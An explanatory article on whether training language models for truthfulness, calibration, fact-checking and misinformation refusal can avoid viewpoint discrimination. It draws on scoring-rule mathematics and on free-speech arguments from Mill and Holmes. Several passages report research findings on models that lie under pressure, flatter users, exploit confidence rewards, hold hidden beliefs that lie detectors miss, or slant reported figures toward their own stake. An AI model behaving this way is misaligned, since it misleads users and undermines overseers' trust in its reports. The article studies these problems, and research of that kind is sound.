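# Can training AI models for truthfulness be separated from viewpoint discrimination?

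## What truthfulness training is and what viewpoint discrimination means

Truthfulness training is how AI developers try to make a language model's statements accurate and the confidence it expresses reasonable. A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text one fragment at a time. Critics argue that some truthfulness training favours one side's political opinions over the other's. They call this viewpoint discrimination, a term from American free-speech law.

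Truthfulness means saying what is true. It differs from honesty, which means saying what the model believes is true, even if the model is wrong.

### One question, four kinds of training

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. Economists who know the evidence still disagree, partly because the effect depends on the size of the rise and on local wages, and partly because nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without it. This makes it a contested empirical claim, meaning a factual claim on which competent, informed people disagree. Whether the minimum wage *ought* to go up is a separate question that also depends on values. In American politics, views on the factual question also line up with party, since opponents of a rise tend to stress lost jobs and supporters tend to doubt them.

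An honesty objective rewards the model for giving its own best estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. If the model estimates that small minimum wage rises eliminate few jobs and large ones eliminate more, an honest model gives that answer to both a union organiser and a restaurant owner.

A calibration objective scores the model's stated confidence. A model that answers "few jobs" with 70% confidence is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it makes at that confidence turn out true. The score doesn't depend on which position the answer supports, so the answer that opens with "economists have proved" is penalised only for overstating its certainty.

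A fact-checking filter compares the model's claims with evidence or sources, then corrects, blocks or penalizes those it judges false. With almost any collection of studies, it would reject the claim that every minimum-wage rise destroys jobs, as well as the claim that no rise ever has. But its verdict on the claim that "most studies find job losses" would depend on which studies it uses and how it counts them.

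Misinformation refusal means the model declines to produce or discuss a claim because a policy classes it as false and harmful. It would probably not affect claims about wages, because developers' published policies mostly cover other topics. But if a policy did list "minimum-wage rises reduce employment", the model would refuse to write an essay defending that claim and would still write one arguing the opposite.

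### How developers train a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. Nothing at this stage marks a sentence as true or false. A model trained on thousands of op-eds about the minimum wage learns to predict what such op-eds say, and learns something about who is right only as a by-product.

Developers then train the model to imitate example answers that people have written or approved. After that they usually collect comparisons: a labeller looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From the comparisons they build a reward model, a second model whose scores help to train the first. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a typical recipe. Its developers take the model that has already learned from example answers,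 replace the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single number *r*, and train it to minimise

−log σ( *r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer) ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's, and only the gap between them counts. Truth appears nowhere in the expression. If labellers prefer answers that play down job losses, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and it does so equally whether the labellers were following the evidence or their own politics.

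The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from the reward model, but for questions with a known answer, developers often use an answer key instead.

The four kinds of training enter this sequence at different points. Developers usually train refusals through example answers and the instructions they give to labellers. A fact-checking filter can be applied to the finished model's answers before they reach the user, without being part of training. It can also supply the reward during training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a method in which the model attaches a confidence to each sentence, and the reward depends on that confidence and on whether a judge finds the sentence factually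 correct.

### Where each gets its idea of truth

Honesty training, in principle, needs no outside authority on the facts, because the standard is the model's own estimate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it matches the actual state of the world, and as honest if it is the most probable answer according to the model's internal picture of the world. Developers' documents do not always use the words this way. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, uses "truthful" for sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true, which is honesty in the sense used here. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that five values now organise the company's equivalent document, the Model Spec.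 One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

Developers cannot see a model's estimates, so they cannot reward honesty directly. Instead, they can reward answers that an evaluator judges true and hope that honesty follows. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, a sufficiently capable model ends up reproducing the evaluator's verdicts, including the mistakes, instead of giving its own best guess. Even if feedback is perfect during training, the model is not guaranteed to be honest on questions where the evaluator would later err. The proofs assume an idealised model that acts optimally under every change in its environment, which no real system does. The result still matters for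 politics, because labellers who consistently misjudge one kind of economic claim would be teaching the model to predict their judgments.

Some experimental evidence supports treating the two targets as different. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained a model to admit, when asked, whether its previous answer had been true, and tested whether this honesty carried over to other situations. One test used hard questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. The carry-over mostly disappeared when the training admissions matched the facts but contradicted the model's apparent belief, and much of it, though not all, returned when they matched the belief instead. So a developer who wants honesty may lose some of it by insisting on correct labels where the model is confidently mistaken.

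Measuring honesty also requires finding out what the model takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressures a model to lie about a proposition, then prompts it about the same proposition three times without the pressure. It counts a lie when the unpressured answers are consistent and the pressured answer contradicts them. It scores accuracy separately, so a model could pass on honesty while being wrong about the minimum wage, as long as it gave the same wrong answer every time.

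Some honesty training has little to do with politics because it concerns the model's own conduct, such as whether it skipped a step. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains how researchers train a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. OpenAI researchers describe this report as a second output "rewarded solely for honesty" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

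Calibration training scores a model's predictions against results. The clearest case is forecasting, where the eventual outcome of an event serves as the label. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model makes four separate probability forecasts for each event, and once the outcome is known, training favours the forecasts that scored better. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested several versions of this idea on 965 questions that the model had not trained on, and every version was better calibrated than the starting model. No labeller's opinion about the event affects the score, although someone still writes the questions and the rules for settling them. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that the pretraining text may already contain questions that have been settled, along with their answers.

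The minimum-wage question does not resolve like that. We can check whether restaurant employment in a state is lower a year after the rise, but not whether the rise caused the drop, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. For such causal questions, a calibration objective has to rely on an answer key, as ordinary question-answering research does. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions that each came with ten paragraphs, sometimes after removing the ones needed to answer. A reward based only on correctness encourages confident guessing, because a lucky guess is rewarded as much as knowledge and admitting ignorance is not rewarded at all. Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy barely changed (62.1% against 63.0%).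 This is a large improvement in calibration to the answer key, since the researchers counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the recorded text. If a key recorded one school's view of the minimum wage as correct, the same method would train the model to judge how likely its answers were to match that view.

Fact-checking filters depend on truth labels, which are marks of true or false that a person, source or procedure has given to claims. Misinformation refusals depend on a policy list. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits users from facilitating misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes or harmful health practices "in order to deceive". This rule depends on the user's purpose, but somebody must still decide which claims are misleading. An archived Anthropic policy went further by including "conspiratorial narratives" aimed at a group or person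 under its misinformation heading. The stated purpose of the company's current *Usage Policy* is to prevent real-world harm.

Developers also disagree that official bodies should decide what is true. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with a government agency or an official scientific body. A model trained this way and a filter built on government publications could reach opposite conclusions about the same sentence.

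### Viewpoint discrimination

Viewpoint discrimination means treating speech worse because of the opinion it expresses. American courts distinguish it from restrictions on subject matter, such as a city's refusal to run any political advertising on its buses. If the city accepted posters supporting a higher minimum wage but rejected posters opposing one, that would be viewpoint discrimination, which courts almost never allow.

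The distinction also applies to chatbots. A model that declines every request to write about the minimum wage follows a subject-matter rule, while a model that writes an essay for a rise but declines to write one against it discriminates by viewpoint. Anthropic's guidance for Claude includes a subject-matter rule. By default, Claude should not share its personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion, though it may discuss the arguments. The same guidance treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. So Claude could decline to say whether raising the minimum wage is a good idea, but it should still give the user a straight answer about the effect on jobs.

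Subject-matter rules can favor one side without saying so. If only one party wants to talk about a topic, banning the topic hurts only that party. A rule against false claims is not clearly a subject-matter rule or a viewpoint rule. It doesn't mention any opinion, but if someone opposes a rise because it eliminates jobs, that factual claim is most of their opinion, so marking the claim false comes close to penalizing the opinion. Most of the disagreement about truthfulness training comes from this overlap between factual claims and opinions.

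The First Amendment's ban on viewpoint discrimination applies to federal, state and local government. A private company that trains its chatbot to favour one side of the wage debate does not violate it, and the company may have free-speech rights of its own in what the chatbot produces. The ban does apply when officials order or pressure a company to favour a view, because then the government is acting.

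People still hold companies to the standard as a matter of ethics, and the companies have given them reasons to. Anthropic notes that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them toward its views could have a much larger effect than one person doing the same. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it values intellectual freedom, and that if its models chose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That remark is about instructions, but a critic can fairly ask why the same modesty shouldn't extend to contested facts. Users also have little chance to notice a slant. Unlike newspaper readers, who can buy a rival paper and compare, they see one answer and not the choices about labels and sources that went into it.

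### Neutral in aim, in procedure or in effect

People arguing about accusations of bias often misunderstand each other because "neutral" has several meanings. A rule is neutral in aim if its makers do not intend it to favour a side. It is neutral in procedure if they apply it the same way to all sides, and neutral in effect if it affects all sides equally.

Suppose a developer with no stake in the minimum wage debate runs a filter over 200 claims, 100 from supporters of an increase and 100 from opponents. The filter applies the same test to every claim. It flags exactly the false ones, which are 10 of the supporters' claims and 30 of the opponents', though the numbers could be reversed. The aim and procedure are neutral, but the effect is not, because opponents receive three times as many corrections.

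The developer could give each side 20 corrections, but only by "correcting" 10 true claims by supporters and letting 10 false ones by opponents through. The procedure would then no longer be neutral, and the filter would no longer be accurate. In a second case, each side makes 20 false claims, but the filter still issues 10 corrections to one side and 30 to the other because its library of studies contains little of one side's research. The developer still means no harm and applies the same test to everybody, but the inequality now comes from the filter's mistakes. An outsider who sees only the number of corrections cannot tell the two cases apart.

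### Four answers

There are four main answers to the question of whether truthfulness training can be separated from viewpoint discrimination. They differ on which of these kinds of neutrality a developer is obliged to maintain and who may label statements as true or false.

- Truth is a neutral standard, so a developer who applies one test of accuracy to every claim does not discriminate, even if one side fails the test more often.
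- Every judge of truth brings a viewpoint, because somebody has to choose the sources, the labellers and the claims worth checking, and those choices are never free of opinion.
- The answer depends on the kind of claim: the two can be kept apart for settled, checkable facts, and much less well where experts disagree or where values are part of the question.
- Agreement across political sides should decide, so that a model treats a claim as settled only when people who otherwise disagree accept it.

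## The view that truth is a neutral standard

According to this view, a rule that rewards true statements is politically neutral, because a statement's truth doesn't depend on who gains from it. If a city's restaurants employ fewer people a year after a minimum-wage increase, that is true whether or not the person reporting it supported the increase.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) made an early case for requiring AI systems to avoid saying false things. The standard does not require them to volunteer information. Its definition of truth is deliberately minimal: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, regardless of the speaker's motives or the listener's reaction.

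Since nobody knows everything that is false, the proposed standard targets "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could have recognised as such. Evaluators would first judge how likely a statement is to be false. They would then check what comparable systems say in the same situation, so that they don't penalise a developer for an error no current system would have caught.

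Evans and colleagues suggest that on contested questions, evaluators should penalise overconfidence and not the position itself. One of their examples is the minimum wage's effect on unemployment. The flat statement "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" would count as negligent. A model could still say that minimum-wage laws don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, as long as it added that many people read the evidence differently. It could also defend the opposite view with the same caveat. Evans and colleagues would even let a model argue that the Earth is flat, provided it mentioned that almost every scientist disagrees, so their rule hardly limits which opinions a model may state.

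### Why sincere confidence scores best

"Overconfident" has an exact meaning for claims that eventually turn out true or false. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating the confidence it really has. One proper rule is the Brier score, which Damani and colleagues used in their calibration training. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false, so a lower score is better.

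Suppose a model estimates a 0.7 probability that restaurant employment in some state will be lower a year after a minimum-wage rise. If it reports a confidence of *q*, its expected loss is

0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*².

Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25, because the penalty falls a little if the claim is true but rises a lot if it is false. Reporting 0.5 also gives 0.25, so exaggerating by 0.2 and hedging by 0.2 raise the expected penalty by the same amount.

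For any belief *p*, the expected loss works out as

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term depends only on how uncertain the model is, so the model can't change it by what it reports. The second term is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. The formula doesn't refer to the subject of the claim or to who would like it to be true. The score also doesn't depend on which side words the question. A model that gives a probability of 0.7 to "employment will be lower" should give 0.3 to "employment will not be lower", and the two reports receive the same score whatever happens.

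Many natural-looking scores lack this property. If the loss were the plain gap between confidence and outcome, without squaring, the expected loss in the example would be 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is lowest when the model claims certainty (*q* = 1). A reward for correctness alone is not proper either, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained on it will be overconfident. This matters for politics because an overconfident model presents any political lean it has as established fact.

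Developers usually want correct answers as well as sincere confidence, and rewards for the two can conflict. Damani and colleagues prove that adding a Brier score penalty to a reward for correctness avoids the conflict. A model that gives an answer with probability *p* of being right, and reports *p*, receives an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by picking the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence in it.

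The logarithmic score is also proper, but the proof does not work for it because its penalties have no upper limit. With natural logarithms, an answer with an even chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. On a difficult political question, a deliberate error would therefore score higher than an honest answer with an even chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports models exploiting confidence rewards on practical datasets.

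### When a model should say it does not know

Most users want an answer or a plain "I don't know" rather than a probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models give confident answers when unsure because the usual tests reward it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) adds that a model that invents answers can score the same as one that declines to answer, if the invented answers are simply marked wrong.

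The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and tell the model about it. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should say it doesn't know. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a slip: with a penalty of 2, answering would pay above 67%.)

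The later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), corrects the penalty and tests it. The researchers put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and stated the scoring in each prompt. The models declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a smaller model, Gemma 27B, also followed such instructions only partially. When the researchers told it a threshold, its decisions to answer depended on both its confidence and the threshold, but it gave its confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have.

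More recent models differ widely in how much they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures this with a "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. In September 2026 the rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. By the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which used a revised set of questions, reported rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

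A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the November page, at 68%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. The firm now counts restraint in its main ranking of models, though Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives it half the weight of accuracy on this test.

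The large gaps between models show that developers can greatly reduce guessing. They don't show whether the remaining guesses favour a party, since the questions cover fields such as law, health and software and the firm doesn't sort them by politics. To be neutral, a developer also has to apply the same confidence threshold to every side's claims. A developer who demanded 90% confidence before the model would mention job losses, but 50% before it would mention higher earnings, would be discriminating by viewpoint even if the formula was sound. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the instructions partly so that people can check the grading against a stated number, even if that number is somewhat arbitrary.

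### Testing honesty apart from accuracy

If honesty could be measured separately from accuracy, a developer could reward it without deciding which political claims are true. *The MASK Benchmark* is the best-known attempt to do this, and it scores lies told under pressure separately from factual errors. One of its propositions is about the 2020 US poverty rate, which was 11.4%. A model that gave this figure when asked directly but denied it in a press statement would be accurate but dishonest.

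Among 27 models of early 2025, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). None of the leading models was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. In the remaining cases, they lied, avoided the question or had no consistent belief to compare with their answer. The proportion of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. So making a model more knowledgeable would not, by itself, have made it more honest.

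Later work suggests that interventions can improve honesty too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests three methods of adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes. The best one raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, with smaller gains on questions about statistics.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether a model changes its answer to please the user. The researchers first asked science and mathematics questions plainly, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user who had already stated an answer. They looked for cases where the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. Each of these is paired with a case that has the same question and biography, but in which the user prefers a different answer and the model keeps its original one. The design would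 transfer easily to politics. A researcher could ask about job losses from the minimum wage, once as a union organiser and once as a restaurant owner. Any difference in the factual answer would count against the model, regardless of who is right about the minimum wage.

A model may also have a stake in the answer. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gave eight models a private number to report and an interest in having the listener believe a higher one. By default, the models reported the true number plus exactly the amount of their bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number, but in politics a user doesn't know the size or direction of a slant and so can't correct for it.

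These tests have two limits. First, they mostly avoid disputed questions. MASK leaves out propositions whose truth is subjective or widely debated, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) drops every question on which the model's ordinary answer disagrees with the accepted one. Second, the tests infer belief from consistent answers, and nobody has a dependable way to check whether those answers reflect what the model believes. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving built 13 models that held hidden beliefs and said the opposite. Detectors that rely on a model's internal activity or on word probabilities did far worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Only a judge reading the models' written reasoning still did well, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs showed up there. The paper concludes that current lie detectors can't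 support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Evans and colleagues had already given a reason not to rely on honesty alone. If a developer rewards a model both for being honest and for saying something false, the model can do both by coming to believe the falsehood. A political party that wanted a sympathetic chatbot could train one on its own literature until the chatbot sincerely agreed, and the chatbot would pass every honesty test. Evans and colleagues therefore prefer to check statements against the facts, which again raises the question of who does the checking.

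### A model can be calibrated overall and still treat one side unfairly

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated for each political side. Suppose it makes 200 political claims, each at 70% confidence, with half favouring side A and half favouring side B. If 80 of the claims favouring side A and 60 of those favouring side B prove true, the model is right 70% of the time overall, but it is underconfident in claims favouring side A and overconfident in claims favouring side B.

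| | Claims favouring A | Claims favouring B | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Proved true | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Average Brier loss at 70% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Average loss if confidence matched each side's record | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, since 70% of its claims proved true, matching its average confidence. But it understates the likelihood of side A's claims by ten points and overstates that of side B's by ten. A developer who published only the overall figure would report a skew against side A as a success. Developers therefore have to check calibration within each political group.

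A defender can reply that the summary figure is at fault, not the scoring rule. The Brier score measures the error on each claim separately, so it does penalise the skew, as the last two rows of the table show. But the penalty is tiny, because a ten-point error adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the average loss. Training may reduce the loss more easily elsewhere.

The easiest way for the model to remove the penalty is to judge claims by whom they help. It could assign 80% probability to every claim that helps side A and 60% to every claim that helps side B. It would then be calibrated within each group, but it would give a true claim for side B less credence than a false claim for side A. Calibration within groups is therefore necessary for fairness but doesn't guarantee it, and a proper scoring rule will reward political stereotyping if the model has no better information.

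The defender replies that a model with better evidence does not need the stereotype. If it can tell which of side B's claims are true, it will raise its confidence in those and lower it in the rest. Its score will then be far below 0.24, and knowing whom a claim helps will add little. A developer can also test for the stereotype directly by giving the model two invented studies of equal quality, one finding job losses and one finding none. With no other evidence, an even-handed model would change its confidence by the same amount after reading each study.

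Checks within groups need many claims. With 100 independent claims a side, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 80 against 60, but with 20 a side, the same proportional gap, 16 against 12, could easily be luck. To detect a gap of only five points with reasonable confidence, an auditor would need nearly 700 settled claims from each side, and few political topics have that many.

Researchers have begun to break down results by party. *Polistemics* (2026) evaluates models as sources of political information in Germany and the Netherlands. When given good information, the models treated the German parties almost equally, with scores between 94% and 99%. When the information was incomplete or contradictory, the average gap between the best- and worst-served party was 4.7 percentage points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. In one condition, Qwen's answers about the left-wing party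 Die Linke scored 28 points below those about the others. Most of the differences came from how well the answers conveyed uncertainty and how faithful they were. The measure of impartiality contributed little, so an audit for slanted wording alone would have missed most of these differences.

### What the formula leaves to people

A scoring rule can only be applied to questions that somebody asks. After a minimum-wage rise, an opponent might ask whether restaurants employ fewer people, and a supporter might ask whether low-paid workers earn more per week. Both questions have answers, and both answers could be yes. A model trained only on the first question would become well calibrated about jobs, but its views on earnings would stay as pretraining left them, even though every answer was scored fairly.

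The same problem affects which facts a model includes. Evans and colleagues accept that a system that says nothing false can still cherry-pick. They suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds, to which a truthful system would have to answer yes if it would. This helps users who already suspect a slant more than those who don't. A defender can also sensibly recommend drawing training questions from both sides, but that is a rule about balance, not truth.

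Somebody also has to decide whether each claim counts as true, and a proper scoring rule passes their mistakes on to the model. Suppose the model gives a claim a 0.7 chance of being true but has learned that the labellers mark claims of this kind as true only 40% of the time. Reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.33 and reporting 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.24, so the rule rewards the model for deferring to the labellers instead of reporting its own belief.

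Evans and colleagues warn that a faction could appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings would then persist because later judges, or AI systems that passed the first tests, rely on them. They suggest that evaluators publish their reasoning, treat many verdicts as provisional and go back to the evidence instead of following precedent. They also favour several evaluating bodies over one, or a decentralised system like Wikipedia or a prediction market, but concede that having more bodies makes it more likely that someone captures at least one of them.

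Some claims, such as that the wage rise *caused* a fall in employment, are never settled. If a developer leaves them out of training, the rule does not correct any lean the model already has on them. The 2021 proposal would let a model take any position on these claims with a suitable caveat, but hold it strictly to related facts that people can check, such as what surveys of economists report. This works well once everybody agrees which claims are unsettled. But if evaluators classify one side's claim as a settled falsehood and its rival as an open question, the model may argue for only one side, and no scoring rule can reveal that the evaluators misclassified the claims.

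Defenders of the rule can accept all this and still ask what should replace it. Developers can add the other side's questions and correct mistaken labels without giving up truth as the goal. But moving an answer away from the model's best estimate means choosing a direction. Lowering a probability of 0.7 to 0.6 on the claim that jobs will fall helps supporters of the wage rise, and raising it to 0.8 helps opponents. Both changes increase the expected Brier loss by 0.01, so the score provides no basis for choosing between them, and whoever chose would be picking a side.

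## The view that every judge of truth brings a viewpoint

Sceptics about truthfulness training argue that whoever chooses the questions, the sources and the labellers picks a side long before training begins. Most accept that factual claims are true or false, but doubt that any person or institution deserves the power to decide which is which for everyone else. Their arguments come mostly from the much older debate about free speech.

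### Mill on silencing false opinions

The best-known arguments are in *On Liberty* (1859), where the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave three main reasons against silencing any opinion, whether by law or public pressure.

An opinion that an authority wants to silence may be true. The authority denies this, but it can feel certain and still be wrong. Mill calls all silencing of discussion "an assumption of infallibility". He notes that people who doubt their own judgement tend to trust "the world" instead, by which they mean their own party, church or class. The accident that makes someone an Anglican in London would have made the same person a Buddhist in Beijing. Labellers who all agree may do so because of a similar accident of background.

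A false opinion may also be partly true. The claim that minimum-wage rises destroy jobs may be wrong about small rises but right about a very large one, and a filter that deletes the claim removes the true part along with the false. Mill thought that the prevailing opinion is rarely the whole truth and that people find the rest only by debating opposing opinions.

Mill argues that when nobody challenges an opinion, even a wholly true one, people hold it as a "dead dogma", can't answer simple objections and gradually forget what it means. He makes an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side.

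Mill considers the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they may also suppress opinions they are confident are false. He replies that we may act on an opinion because nobody has managed to refute it, but we may not assume it is true in order to stop people from trying. People could be confident in Newton's physics because anyone was free to attack it.

Mill also rejects suppressing opinions for being harmful rather than false, because whether an opinion does harm is also disputable and depends partly on whether it is true. The same objection applies when a model refuses to produce misinformation. If it refuses only claims that are both false and harmful, it refuses fewer claims, but it also has to judge harm, which it can get wrong.

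### Holmes and the marketplace of ideas

The comparison with a market comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, a US Supreme Court justice. The National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States* recounts that a group of Russian immigrants received twenty-year sentences for leaflets attacking the government's decision to send troops to Eastern Europe. The Court upheld the convictions in 1919, but Holmes dissented, writing that the "best test of truth" is whether a thought can "get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He limited his argument to opinions and exhortations, and allowed an exception for speech that threatens immediate harm.

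The marketplace-of-ideas argument can be set out as follows:

1. Anyone who judges which opinions are true can be mistaken.
2. If a judge silences an opinion, other people lose the means of discovering the mistake.
3. When people can argue freely, true opinions tend to win acceptance over false ones.
4. So people will believe more truths if nobody silences opinions for being false.

Premise 3 is a prediction about audiences. Someone who finds it too optimistic can replace it with the claim that no authority is accurate and impartial enough to decide what others may hear. This supports a more modest conclusion, that an authority with the power to silence errors would do more harm than the errors, and leaves open whether people will find the truth.

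Mill had some sympathy with both versions. He thought that where people can discuss opinions, the wrong ones gradually give way to facts and argument. But he called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and that the authorities put it down each time. In his view, truth's real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it after it has been suppressed.

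### Competition does not reliably produce true beliefs

The prediction about audiences has held up poorly. The law professor Stanley Ingber calls the theory "a legitimizing myth" in *The Marketplace of Ideas* (1984). He argues that the prediction unrealistically assumes that people of every background can discover the same truth and can judge an idea separately from how it is presented. Ideas that support established interests also have an advantage, because those interests have more money and better access to the mass media, and because most people grew up with such ideas.

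Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, reject on economic grounds the thesis that people would hold more true beliefs if market forces alone regulated speech. They argue that its supporters misunderstand what competitive markets maximise. A market gives buyers more of what they will pay for, which may be reassurance rather than truth. Information is also an unusual product, because buyers don't know what a message contains until they receive it, and even then they may be unable to tell whether it is true. For example, someone who reads a flawed study of the minimum wage may never discover the flaws.

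In *Facts and the First Amendment* (2009), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer starts from false beliefs that persist even though the correction is easy to find, such as the belief that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. He lists many things besides truth that make people accept a claim, including the speaker's charisma, repetition, pictures and whether the claim makes them feel good. He also points out that Milton, Mill and Holmes were mostly defending religious, moral and political opinions, and said little about whether free debate corrects plain factual errors.

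Schauer also argues that "more truth" can be ambiguous. Suppose that in one society of 100 people, 20 believe a truth, 10 believe the opposite and 70 have no opinion. In another, 40 believe the truth, 50 believe the opposite and 10 have no opinion. Free debate might move a society from the first state to the second, and it's unclear whether that would be progress. If each true belief counts as +1 and each false one as −*c*, the societies score 20 − 10*c* and 40 − 50*c*. The second is better off only if *c* is less than 0.5, meaning a false belief does less than half as much harm as a true one does good. Developers face the same question when they set the penalty for wrong answers in a model's training, and they can't settle it with facts about the topics the model is asked about, such as the minimum wage.

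### Distrust of judges survives, at a cost

Many of these criticisms also apply to judges of truth, so they don't show that an official judge would do better. If background and packaging distort what ordinary people accept, they can also distort what labellers and officials accept, and an official's mistake affects everybody at once.

Ingber accepts this, and rejects government correction of the market he has just criticised. He warns that such correction could become "a massive censorship system masquerading as marketplace reform". His main example is the fairness doctrine, an American rule that required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views. Some stations avoided controversial subjects because a critical programme could bring demands for free reply time. In the same way, a developer who penalises a model for every unbalanced political answer could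 easily end up with a model that avoids politics.

Goldman and Cox give two reasons to distrust the state as a regulator of speech: it often has an interest in the outcome, and it may not be competent. But they add that regulation may still promote truth in some cases, though most of their examples are open to debate. Schauer thinks distrust of government is the real reason American law protects political falsehoods. A governing party that could punish false campaign statements could use that power against its challengers, which might do more harm than the false statements themselves.

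Distrusting every judge of truth leaves many false beliefs in circulation, and some of them hurt people. Schauer's examples include Holocaust denial and the theory that white doctors created AIDS. Anyone who defends this distrust has to accept such harm or find ways to reduce it without silencing anyone. Schauer suggests that governments can still use their own speech to correct falsehoods, and that teachers and librarians can favour the truth in their work.

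The fact that every judge has a viewpoint doesn't mean that all judges are equally unreliable. American regulators already punish false advertising of weight-loss products and false statements about securities, and few people doubt that someone can judge whether weight-loss earrings work. Schauer grants that values influence which facts people notice and how they describe them, but they are still facts. A labeller's politics may explain why she checked a claim about job losses before one about earnings, but we still have to look at the evidence to find out whether her verdict on job losses is correct.

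### What this means for training a model

Training a model on everything without truth labels would not ensure accuracy, because it relies on the discredited prediction about audiences. A large collection of text records what people chose to write and copy, and they chose for all the reasons Schauer gives, so the model learns their errors too. Training on comparisons between answers adds the problem of packaging that Ingber describes, since a labeller may prefer the better-written answer to the more accurate one.

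The distrust of judges has more to say about training, and it affects the four kinds of training differently.

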